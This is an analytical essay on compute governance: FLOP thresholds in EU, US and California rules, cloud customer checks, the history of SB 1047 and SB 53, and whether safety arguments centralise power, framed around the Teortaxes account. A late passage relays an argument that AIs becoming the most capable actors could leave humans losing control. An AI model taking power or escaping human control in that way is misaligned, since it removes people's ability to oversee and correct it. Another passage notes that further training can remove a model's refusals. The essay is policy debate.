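# Teortaxes on compute governance, training thresholds and AI safety bills

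## The account and the rules it opposes

Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex) is a pseudonymous X account that closely follows the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, defends developers that publish their models for anyone to download, and argues against regulating AI through computing power. Since 2023, the European Union, the United States and California have each adopted such rules, which attach duties to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. American officials have also proposed that cloud companies check who rents their machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the most fiercely debated bill, California's SB 1047, in September 2024.

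### Teortaxes and its posts

DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, which means it publishes the parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users own the models they download, whereas a model behind a company's website is only on loan under the company's terms. If AI becomes central to economic life, that could be the difference between "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". The drawback, according to the same essay, is that nobody can control how people use a model they have already downloaded, and some of those people are criminals.

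The account's posts reach many readers second-hand. Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, a page of links about the company on the essayist Gwern Branwen's site, lists Teortaxes alongside two interviews with DeepSeek's founder. A daily newsletter that summarizes AI discussion on X also tags the account, for instance in an issue that covered GLM-4.7-Flash, a small Chinese open-weight model. Such a tag shows that Teortaxes took part in the day's discussion, but not what Teortaxes argued.

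The record of the account's opinions consists of short posts, many of which readers can now reach only through archives or quotations in other people's writing. Quotations usually omit the surrounding thread, and people often choose a post to quote because it is sharp. The record can therefore show what Teortaxes wrote on a given date, but it gives much weaker support for attributing a worked-out theory of regulation to the account. A missing post on some question is not evidence of a view either way.

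In a post of 24 February 2026, Teortaxes wrote that many people may become unemployable. The account's case against compute rules therefore cannot rest on AI being weak or a bubble. But the post concerns jobs, while most supporters of the rules below were motivated by the expectation that AI will kill people. Someone can doubt that and still expect AI to displace most workers.

### Why regulators count computation

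Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run it. A large group of researchers, with lead authors at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge, published the standard case for it in February 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) found computing power easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, for four reasons.

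Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because chips and the operations they perform can be counted. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need, so a government can influence the whole supply by influencing a few companies. Sastry and colleagues also warned that careless versions of the policy could damage privacy and centralise power, so the policy's opponents were not the first to raise that worry.

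Regulators cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, but they can detect a large training run while it is under way, or require the developer to announce it. This makes computing power an attractive point of control for open-weight models, whose later use is the hardest to control.

The unit in all these rules is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. The total over a training run measures how much computation the model took. (The similar-looking FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine.) For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

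training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which accounts for the other four. Only "active" parameters are counted because some models, including DeepSeek's, send each token through only part of the network.

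DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another open-weight model from 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is a large part of its appeal to lawmakers, who otherwise have to wait for a finished model and then agree on how to test it. People disagree about whether the resulting number tracks danger.

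### Thresholds and customer checks

The European Union set the lowest of the main thresholds. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. If the presumption stands, the developer has to evaluate the model, test it against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act exempts open-weight developers from some of its paperwork, unless their model poses systemic risk. By the formula, Llama 3.1 405B falls above the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 below it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and it can change the threshold. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission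 gained the power to fine developers for breaches in August 2026.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and required less. Developers above it had to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and required reports from owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, ending the federal reporting requirement at 10^26 FLOP.

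Proposed know-your-customer rules have the same target but apply to cloud providers, which would have to establish the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks must do with their clients. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Part of the rule's legal basis was the executive order that Trump later revoked.

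The rule that took effect in November 2026 is an export control. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also extends licence requirements for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to close a gap in existing restrictions, which let companies that could not import the chips rent them in a third country.

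A data centre cannot comply with the 2026 rule without learning who its larger customers are and who owns them, so the rule indirectly introduces a customer check. Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer's parent company is based, whereas the 2023 order applied according to how much computation a model took to train, regardless of who trained it. DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so the 2026 rule covers it however small its models are.

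### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed the final version at the end of August. The bill changed a good deal in between, so a post about it from May 2024 and one from September are about different versions. People also kept arguing about outdated versions.

According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the final text applied to a "covered model", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and whose training computation cost at least $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts.

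As computing became cheaper, the second condition, on cost, would have become the real boundary and exempted larger and larger models. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of the time, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second at the usual precision, and a real training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take roughly 69 million chip-hours. The run costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill applies, but at $1.40 it costs about $97 million and the bill does not apply. DeepSeek-V3 was far below both thresholds. DeepSeek put the rental cost of its training run at about $5.6 million.

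The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, often for a special purpose. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on the duties of its developer. Below that threshold the result was a derivative, and the original developer remained responsible for it, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 3 × 10^25 operations is about 12 trillion tokens by the formula, or roughly four-fifths of what Meta used to train the original, so practically everyone who adapted a downloaded model would have stayed below the threshold. That protected small developers, and it left a company that published a covered model's weights responsible for versions it had never seen.

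Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's Attorney General. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through such routes as biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It then had to take reasonable care to prevent that harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Yearly outside audits were to start in 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

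The shutdown duty alarmed people who work with open weights because it seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every downloaded copy of a model. The privacy committee of the California State Assembly explained in its analysis of the bill that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, not copies on other people's computers. The final text kept that limit. The committee also pointed out that the bill set up no licensing system and banned no model for its size. That is accurate, though a prohibition on releasing a model with "unreasonable risk" could have had a similar effect in a particular case, depending on how a court read the phrase.

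Know-your-customer rules required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity of any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and keep the records. Operators also had to be able to cut off the machines.

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue when a violation had led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer's penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the maximum was at least $10 million even for the smallest covered model. Courts could also award damages. The bill required reasonable care, so harm alone did not make a developer liable.

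The version the state Senate passed in May was harsher and vaguer. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with power to change the threshold, and possible perjury charges over what developers certified about their safety measures. That version also covered any model that matched a 10^26-FLOP model on "relevant benchmarks", regardless of how much compute its own training used, so a small, efficient model could have come under the bill if it performed well enough.

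The bill had no cost condition at that stage. Wiener's office, on its California State Senate site, mentioned $100 million only as an estimate of what a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost. The June amendments made that figure a legal requirement and removed the benchmark test. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought this fully answered the complaint that the bill would crush small companies, but conceded that developers near the threshold would now have to know the market price of computing power to tell whether the bill covered them. In August the legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provision, lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care, and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

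Supporters' descriptions of SB 1047 also became outdated as the bill changed. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* said that people who modify open models would not have to do anything, because every duty fell on the original developer. That was a fair account of the draft at the time, but the final text made an exception for the very largest modifications. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* says that developers would disclose their precautions to the California Department of Technology, but the final bill gave that role to the Attorney General.

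Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, when smaller and more specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

### What SB 53 kept

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, also by Wiener, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 line and counts the computation from later fine-tuning towards it. It replaces the $100 million cost condition with a test of company size. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Those companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All developers above the computation line must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state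 about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns, as SB 1047 would have.

SB 53 omits most of what made SB 1047 frightening to open-weight developers. It has no shutdown requirement, no general prohibition on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk, no compulsory outside audit and no customer checks by cluster operators. Its civil penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, while SB 1047's grew with the cost of the training run. A company above the threshold mainly has to state publicly and truthfully what it is doing about the risks.

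## The objections to thresholds, customer checks and SB 1047

Critics of compute rules mainly object that FLOP measures what goes into a model rather than how dangerous it is, that better algorithms make any fixed threshold obsolete, that customer checks turn into surveillance of computing, and that liability for derivatives would end open-weight releases. None of the dated Teortaxes posts on record makes any of these objections, so the arguments tested here come from other critics. Teortaxes mostly wrote about how good DeepSeek's models are, and a few of those posts are relevant to the evidence.

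In late December 2024, days after DeepSeek-V3 came out, Teortaxes complained that AidanBench, a private test on which the model had done badly, "collapses multiple dimensions into one value". Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek v3: The Six Million Dollar Model* includes the exchange. The complaint was about a test of how varied a model's answers are, so it does not establish a position on regulation, although a critic could say the same of FLOP.

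### What DeepSeek-V3 shows about a fixed line

Defenders of thresholds accept that FLOP measures an input. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using FLOP to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and is easy to quantify. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends thresholds as the best way to keep the burden of regulation down. Newsom had asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead, which would require them to test every model. On this view, a threshold only selects which developers to examine, and should be judged by how often it selects the wrong ones.

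DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case. Training it took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of SB 1047's. Mowshowitz gives the number of training tokens as 15.1 trillion, slightly more than DeepSeek's technical report does, but that would raise the total by only 2%. The total can be checked separately against the chip time DeepSeek reported for the main training run, about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800s. This implies 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of what an H800 can do at the usual precision, which is a believable rate for a large run.

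The result depends heavily on counting only the active parameters. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold, although training did not involve most of that arithmetic.

Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and V3 is below it. But Mowshowitz thought V3 was clearly the best open model of its day and plausibly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o. If he was right, the presumption applied only to the weaker of the two open models.

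The ranking was less clear than the published benchmarks suggested. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes ran 10,000 short prompts to test how well models follow instructions. V3 scored 51.7%, level with GPT-4o but behind Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller Meta model, at 59%. Teortaxes also criticized V3, calling "doom loops", in which the model repeats itself endlessly, its "most atrocious failure mode". Teortaxes thought DeepSeek still trailed the Western frontier in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

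The example's main limitation is that it doesn't show V3 was dangerous. A threshold fails when it exempts a model that can help someone do serious harm, and good general scores are weak evidence that a model can do that. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), no publicly disclosed model had reached SB 1047's threshold as of July 2024. The bill's drafters were targeting future models, so a bill that exempted V3 was working as they intended. The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments and the computation behind the in-house reasoning model that generated some of V3's fine-tuning data.

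### Better algorithms and longer reasoning

Computing power costs money, so developers try to use less of it whether or not a law also encourages it. This is Dean Ball's main argument in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, where he doubts that thresholds will stay useful for long.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker had made a fuller case in a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which Meta's far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. The models differ less in training computation than in size, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as much.

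If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, an ability that first appears in a 10^26 run is within reach of a 10^25 run about 27 months later. Developers who follow a known path may need less time. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025), relays an estimate that a "chaser" needs only a tenth of the pioneer's computing power. At that ratio, a threshold could cover the leading closed models and miss the open models that catch up with them.

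Reasoning models made the objection stronger in 2025. Developers train these models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, by rewarding correct solutions to problems that can be checked automatically. DeepSeek built R1, released that January, on top of V3. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, called R1 "an o1-level reasoning model", referring to OpenAI's own o1. By DeepSeek's later figures, the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, some 5% of what V3 had needed, so a large gain in ability barely changed the total that a regulator would count.

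Other developers could then copy the skill with even less compute. According to Mowshowitz, about 800,000 examples of good reasoning were enough to turn other models into reasoners, and the researcher Alex Dimakis reported beating an early version of o1 with 17,000. If each of the 800,000 examples ran to 5,000 tokens, one pass over them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

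Some of the computation also moved out of training. Reasoning models tend to do better when they write more before answering. Whoever runs the model pays for that extra computation with each question, and a training threshold does not count it. DeepSeek was reducing this computation too. In an August 2025 post quoted in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* (2025), Teortaxes wrote that DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed to have the same "performance ceiling" as its predecessor but used at most half as many reasoning tokens.

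Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Simon Willison's weblog (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a DeepSeek V4 Flash model with 304 billion parameters ahead of MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion. But a smaller model can take more computation to train than a larger one if its developer trains it on more tokens, so the parameter counts do not show which of the two took less.

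Defenders reply that efficiency gains also help the developers with the most chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* calls this the "performance effect". If a technique lets developers match last year's best model on a small cluster, those with a large cluster can use it to build a stronger one. The authors are glad that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Mowshowitz likewise argues that DeepSeek did not make thresholds pointless, because its methods would have worked better with more computation and the larger labs could now adopt them.

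That reply is persuasive about where new abilities will first appear, but it does not address what happens when models trained with less compute than the threshold acquire the same abilities. If an ability is dangerous, a fixed threshold gives regulators some warning before it spreads, perhaps two years on the assumption above and less if other developers catch up quickly. That warning is useful, but it is much less than control over the ability.

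Regulators can change the threshold, as the EU's rules allow and SB 1047 would have allowed from 2027, but they would first have to choose between two purposes that a single threshold can't serve. They would have to lower it as algorithms improve to keep covering models with a given ability, but raise it as training runs grow to keep covering only the few leading developers.

### Chips as a bottleneck

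In February 2026 Teortaxes responded to an allegation that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American export rules bar from China. Teortaxes doubted the claim but said that a Blackwell cluster would bode well for DeepSeek's next model.

The second remark makes sense only if better chips would produce a better model. It implies that DeepSeek could still use more computing power, more than a year after V3 had made the company famous for needing so little. Export controls rest on the same factual premise. Someone can accept that premise and still oppose the controls, and people who want DeepSeek to succeed have good reason to resent a shortage they believe is real. The remark is also irrelevant to whether a training threshold identifies dangerous models.

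Other evidence also indicates that chips were holding DeepSeek back. Mowshowitz notes that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, named access to chips as the limiting factor in November 2024. Press reports quoted in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* say that the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's chips in 2025, but that persistent technical problems in training on them delayed its next model, and the company went back to Nvidia chips for training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's lead in total computing power at about ten to one, equivalent to one to two years of progress, and finds no strong evidence that Chinese developers make up for it with greater efficiency.

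Some people took V3 as proof that export controls had failed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) explains that DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American controls and which matched the restricted H100 in performance. The Commerce Department spotted the mistake within a month but didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. The H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20, the chip that remained legal. Training V3 took about two months on roughly 2,000 H800s and would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s, used equally well. Tighter rules could have delayed V3 or made it more expensive, though a company with enough H20s could still have trained it.

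A shortage of chips may also have made DeepSeek more efficient. Mowshowitz concedes this but still considers V3 an argument for strong controls. A reader replied that strict controls could lead to better designs and smarter systems, the opposite of what the controls' supporters want. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with plentiful chips, but the Blackwell remark suggests that Teortaxes expected more hardware to help.

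### Customer checks and surveillance

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that customer checks could warn governments of sudden advances in AI and close loopholes in export controls. The worry about surveillance comes from how much a provider would have to find out about its customers. In the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim wanted "a registry of everybody who has more than 5,000 chips", and then to know who was using many of them "and maybe for what". Heim also acknowledged that cloud companies build their business on not knowing what customers do with the machines.

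A cloud company already knows who pays for its services, but finding out what a customer is computing is far more intrusive. *Governing Through the Cloud* tries to limit the intrusion by relying on non-confidential information that providers largely have already, which it says can reveal how much computation a job uses and whether it is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model). Training and inference are harder to tell apart with reasoning models, because developers train them by having them generate huge numbers of trial answers, which looks much like serving customers from the outside.

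At 10^26 FLOP, the checks would affect very few people. A training run of that size takes about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, and would take a single chip nearly 8,000 years. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that using every personal computer for AI would add only about 10% to the available computing power, so home computers are not a serious loophole either.

If regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, they would answer the complaint about obsolete thresholds but strengthen the one about surveillance. Training V3 in 90 days at the same rate takes about 1,100 H100s, and far more customers rent clusters of that size, many of them for work unrelated to leading AI models.

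### Derivatives and open weights under SB 1047

In 2024 Senator Wiener defended SB 1047 before a sceptical crowd at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that critics feared liability under the bill would discourage companies such as Meta from releasing open-weight models. That would hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own. Wiener answered that he supported open source. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren, who objected that the bill would harm open-source development by "applying liability to downstream use".

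Much of the dispute between Mowshowitz and Ball was about drafts that the legislature later changed. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz defended a version under which a developer had no duties if its model was below 10^26 FLOP and was not expected to match the best models of 2024. He wrote that the only open model near the threshold was the large Llama 3 that Meta was preparing. Ball attacked the harsher version that the Senate passed in May.

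Ball had a good point about that version's benchmark test. V3 used a thirtieth of the computation at the threshold but had scores comparable to GPT-4o's, so the developer of a model like it could not easily have known whether the test applied. The June amendments removed that uncertainty, and Ball's criticism does not apply to the final text. But they also removed the bill's only answer to Ball's other complaint, that developers can reach the same ability with less computation. Basing the law on computation instead of performance makes efficient developers' duties clearer, but the law then falls behind as algorithms improve.

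Some criticism was wrong about the final bill. After an amendment, From the New World said the bill would fine researchers enough to bankrupt any individual or small company, but the cost conditions in the final text excluded both. Even Llama 3.1 405B was below the threshold, so the bill would not have covered people who adapted it.

The worry was more reasonable for whatever Meta released next. The developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care to keep the model and its smaller derivatives from causing a critical harm. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. It loses those options when it publishes the weights, and Mowshowitz himself observes that further training can easily remove a model's reluctance to discuss a topic. The developer would therefore have had to take most of its precautions before release, by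 testing how dangerous the model could become if a hostile user modified it.

The developer could publish a model if those tests showed that even a modified version could not materially help anyone cause mass casualties. If they showed that it could, publication would probably have been unlawful, which was the purpose of the bill. Ambiguous results would have been the difficult case, and cautious lawyers would often have advised keeping the weights private, because much of the benefit of an open release goes to other people while the liability stays with the developer. The bill would probably have discouraged some open releases of the very largest models, but it would not have ended open-weight release.

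In his analysis of the June amendments, Mowshowitz argues that a company spending over $100 million on computing power is no "little guy". That does not answer this narrower objection, because start-ups that rely on free models could lose them if a large developer chose not to publish, even though the bill imposed no duty on the start-ups.

A government could also place duties on the companies that host open models. Mowshowitz considered this after R1's release, but said he did not want such restrictions at the time. He thought a ban on hosting a particular model in America and Europe would have a large practical effect but would not stop determined people from using copies they already had. Such a ban could also apply to a model developed abroad. V3 was too small to be covered by SB 1047, so Californians could have kept downloading it even if the bill had persuaded Meta to keep its next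 model private.

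## The charge that doom arguments serve central control

Any rule about who may train or publish a powerful model gives someone the power to decide. Critics of safety-policy organisations, meaning groups that research or lobby for rules against catastrophic AI risk, suspect that this power is the point of the rules. Set out in steps, the charge is:

1. Safety-policy organisations hold that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity.
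2. Preventing that means being able to stop dangerous training runs, which takes control over computing power.
3. Only states, and the few companies that can afford to comply, could hold that control.
4. The doom argument therefore works as a justification for centralising AI.

No Teortaxes post on record sets out the whole sequence. The closest, from 27 February 2026, is about who steers the state and does not mention compute, so the link to it is a reconstruction. Other critics made the charge openly. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that rules which centralise power "in the name of 'safety'" could undo the gains of the Enlightenment, and recommended supporting open models and regulating high-risk applications.

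The phrase "works as a justification" covers two claims. The first is that the organisations want control and talk about extinction to get it. The second is that the rules would centralise AI even if every advocate were sincere. Testing the first claim means looking at what the organisations did when safety and control required different choices. The second depends on who gains power under a given rule.

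*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* explains why critics tend to conflate the two. People often ignore the stated reasons for a policy and judge it by its net effect on the balance of power. This is useful because so many arguments are excuses that power-seekers think up afterwards. It helps people decide whether to support a policy, but it can't show that anyone was lying.

### The post of February 2026

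Teortaxes wrote the February post as the US government moved against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to the post, Teortaxes had expected in 2023 that "unaligned utilitarians" would steer state policy, but the state was now crushing them.

Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused limits and moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Months later Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, was still writing that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter", in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI #179 Part 2*.

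Teortaxes does not identify the utilitarians in the post, but most likely meant effective altruists and the safety advocates close to them, including people at Anthropic. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it draws heavily on utilitarian ethics. It also supplied much of the early money and staff for work on AI risk. "Unaligned" is that field's own word for an AI whose goals differ from those of the people it serves, so the phrase looks like a joke at the field's expense.

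On that reading, Teortaxes withdraws the earlier fear that people with unusual moral views would capture the state, having instead found the state punishing them for setting conditions on its use of their product. Teortaxes does not withdraw the worry about central control, and a state that can break a leading developer over a contract may be a stronger central power than the one Teortaxes had feared. The quarrel has little bearing on compute rules, since it concerned what a customer could do with a finished model.

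An episode in June 2026 fits the charge more closely. According to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026), the government restricted Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most advanced models, to US citizens on national security grounds. The export-control specialist Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department did this in a private letter to Anthropic, and that some of the letter's details remain unreported. The letter regulated access from abroad and access by foreign nationals inside the United States, which American law can treat as an export.

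Critics said Anthropic had got what it asked for. Jacobin pointed to Anthropic's long and successful lobbying for strict export controls and argued that the company and the White House were less divided than they looked. In *Dangerous Technology For Americans Only*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) understood the mockery, because Anthropic had spent years describing its technology as dangerous and in need of strict control, and the government now appeared to have believed it. But he thought dwelling on the irony was a distraction.

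The June letter is good evidence that a government can use warnings about AI for its own ends, but it is weaker evidence about the doom argument in particular. The official justification was national security, and when Representative Ted Lieu later cited the two models in support of a bill, he complained that they had insufficient guardrails. A government worried about foreign hackers could have sent the same letter even if it had never encountered the argument that AI might end humanity.

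*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* similarly argues that the movement's warnings helped to inspire the leading AI companies, and that the American government will follow its own habits whatever the movement advises. If that is right, doom arguments may well centralise control of AI, but the people making them will not hold that control.

### Whether compute rules concentrate power

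Sastry and colleagues, who wrote the standard case for compute governance, took the effect claim seriously enough to propose safeguards. They recommended exempting small-scale computing, choosing methods that protect privacy, and using compute controls only against risks grave enough to justify acting in advance. They also wanted governments to review regularly which hardware the rules cover and to give procedural protections to those affected. But a government can adopt the controls without the safeguards, and the June letter, which was private and addressed to a single company, included few of them.

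A more radical objection is that strict controls could raise the risk of catastrophe. Advocates of slowing down often ignore enforcement when they weigh a large risk of extinction against a delay that hardly matters on a cosmic scale. Whoever controlled computing power worldwide would hold enormous power, partly because enforcement would have to be severe and partly because the resource is so important. The result might be a permanent authoritarian society, which would also be an irreversible catastrophe.

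This objection has force against a global regime but very little against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. The remaining question is how easily a law like SB 53 could grow into a global regime. Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball warned during the SB 1047 debate that new regulators look for more things to regulate. A reader of Mowshowitz's guide to SB 1047 thought the amended text still allowed this. The reader imagined a governor who is furious about a fake image and wants the Attorney General to shut down Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. The Attorney General would point out that the law covers only catastrophic harm, but the reader doubted this would stop the state.

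In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply rules like SB 53's nationwide. It would add an emergency shutdown power, permanently override state laws on the subject and put enforcement under a single official in the Commerce Department. Mowshowitz is wary of that design because nobody else could enforce the law if the official chose not to, a reason that critics of central control seldom give. He also reports that the first analysis he saw concluded that the bill would not kill open-weight AI but was still awful because the regulator could move the thresholds.

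Defenders of regulation reply that AI concentrates power without government help. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and economies of scale favour whoever already has them. Publishing the weights only partly corrects this. In January 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that free weights "distribute [power] to the compute-rich", since a downloaded model is more useful to someone who can run a million copies than to someone who can run one. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, agreed that compute would still matter a lot but thought Roon was wrong to treat access to the best models as a side issue.

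Mowshowitz goes further in *On DeepSeek's r1*, arguing that if nobody can control events, decentralising power empowers the most capable actors on the planet, whether those are humans or AIs. If AIs are the most capable, people would have to hand more and more decisions to their AIs or lose to competitors who did, and humans could lose control even if no person or AI meant any harm.

This argument depends on the premise that AIs will soon be more capable than people at nearly everything. If so, open weights may not keep power in many human hands. Readers who reject the premise will see a familiar argument for putting the state in charge. Even if the premise is granted, Mowshowitz has shown that decentralisation carries a danger, but not that a central authority would be safe.

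Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered the charge of tyranny in a post titled *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He was defending Plan A, a proposal by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* to restrict the specialised chips that train leading models. The plan would not affect ordinary laptops and gaming computers at first. If consumer hardware output seemed on course to reach about twice current levels, governments might have to cap and trade production, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both.

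His readers mostly argued about whether a distinction between graphics chips and AI chips would be workable. One objected that graphics and AI both come down to linear algebra, so a chip that could not do the arithmetic would hardly be a chip. Others replied that AI chips are already optimised for a narrow kind of calculation, and that training on ordinary graphics cards costs perhaps ten times as much. One reader pointed out that the law often draws arbitrary lines, such as the American food inspection limit of three rodent hairs per 100 grams of apple butter.

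A better objection was that chipmakers would design a product that fell just outside the rules, it would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would widen the rules to catch it. Regulators who did not want to do this every year would have a reason to widen them much further.

Alexander's defence therefore works for the near term, when the proposal would affect almost no one's own computer. It is less reassuring about a future in which home hardware can train models that are now at the frontier. Plan A provides for tighter rules at that point, and future officials would decide how tight to make them.

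### The motives of SB 1047's backers

Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* is a clear example of an argument from motive. It predicts that the bill would bring "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI", and presents this as unsurprising because the Center for AI Safety, which it describes as based on effective altruism, co-sponsored the bill and helped draft it. The connection was public and helps explain why the bill concentrated on catastrophic harm, but it does not show that the sponsors cared more about control than about the harm.

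The sponsors' conduct over the amendments is better evidence. They kept supporting the bill after the legislature dropped the regulator it would have created, the Frontier Model Division. Even From the New World, which called the bill "anti-AI", granted that the amendments had improved it, above all on criminal liability. A group that mainly wanted a central authority over AI would have had good reason to fight for the new agency, or to abandon the bill once the agency was gone.

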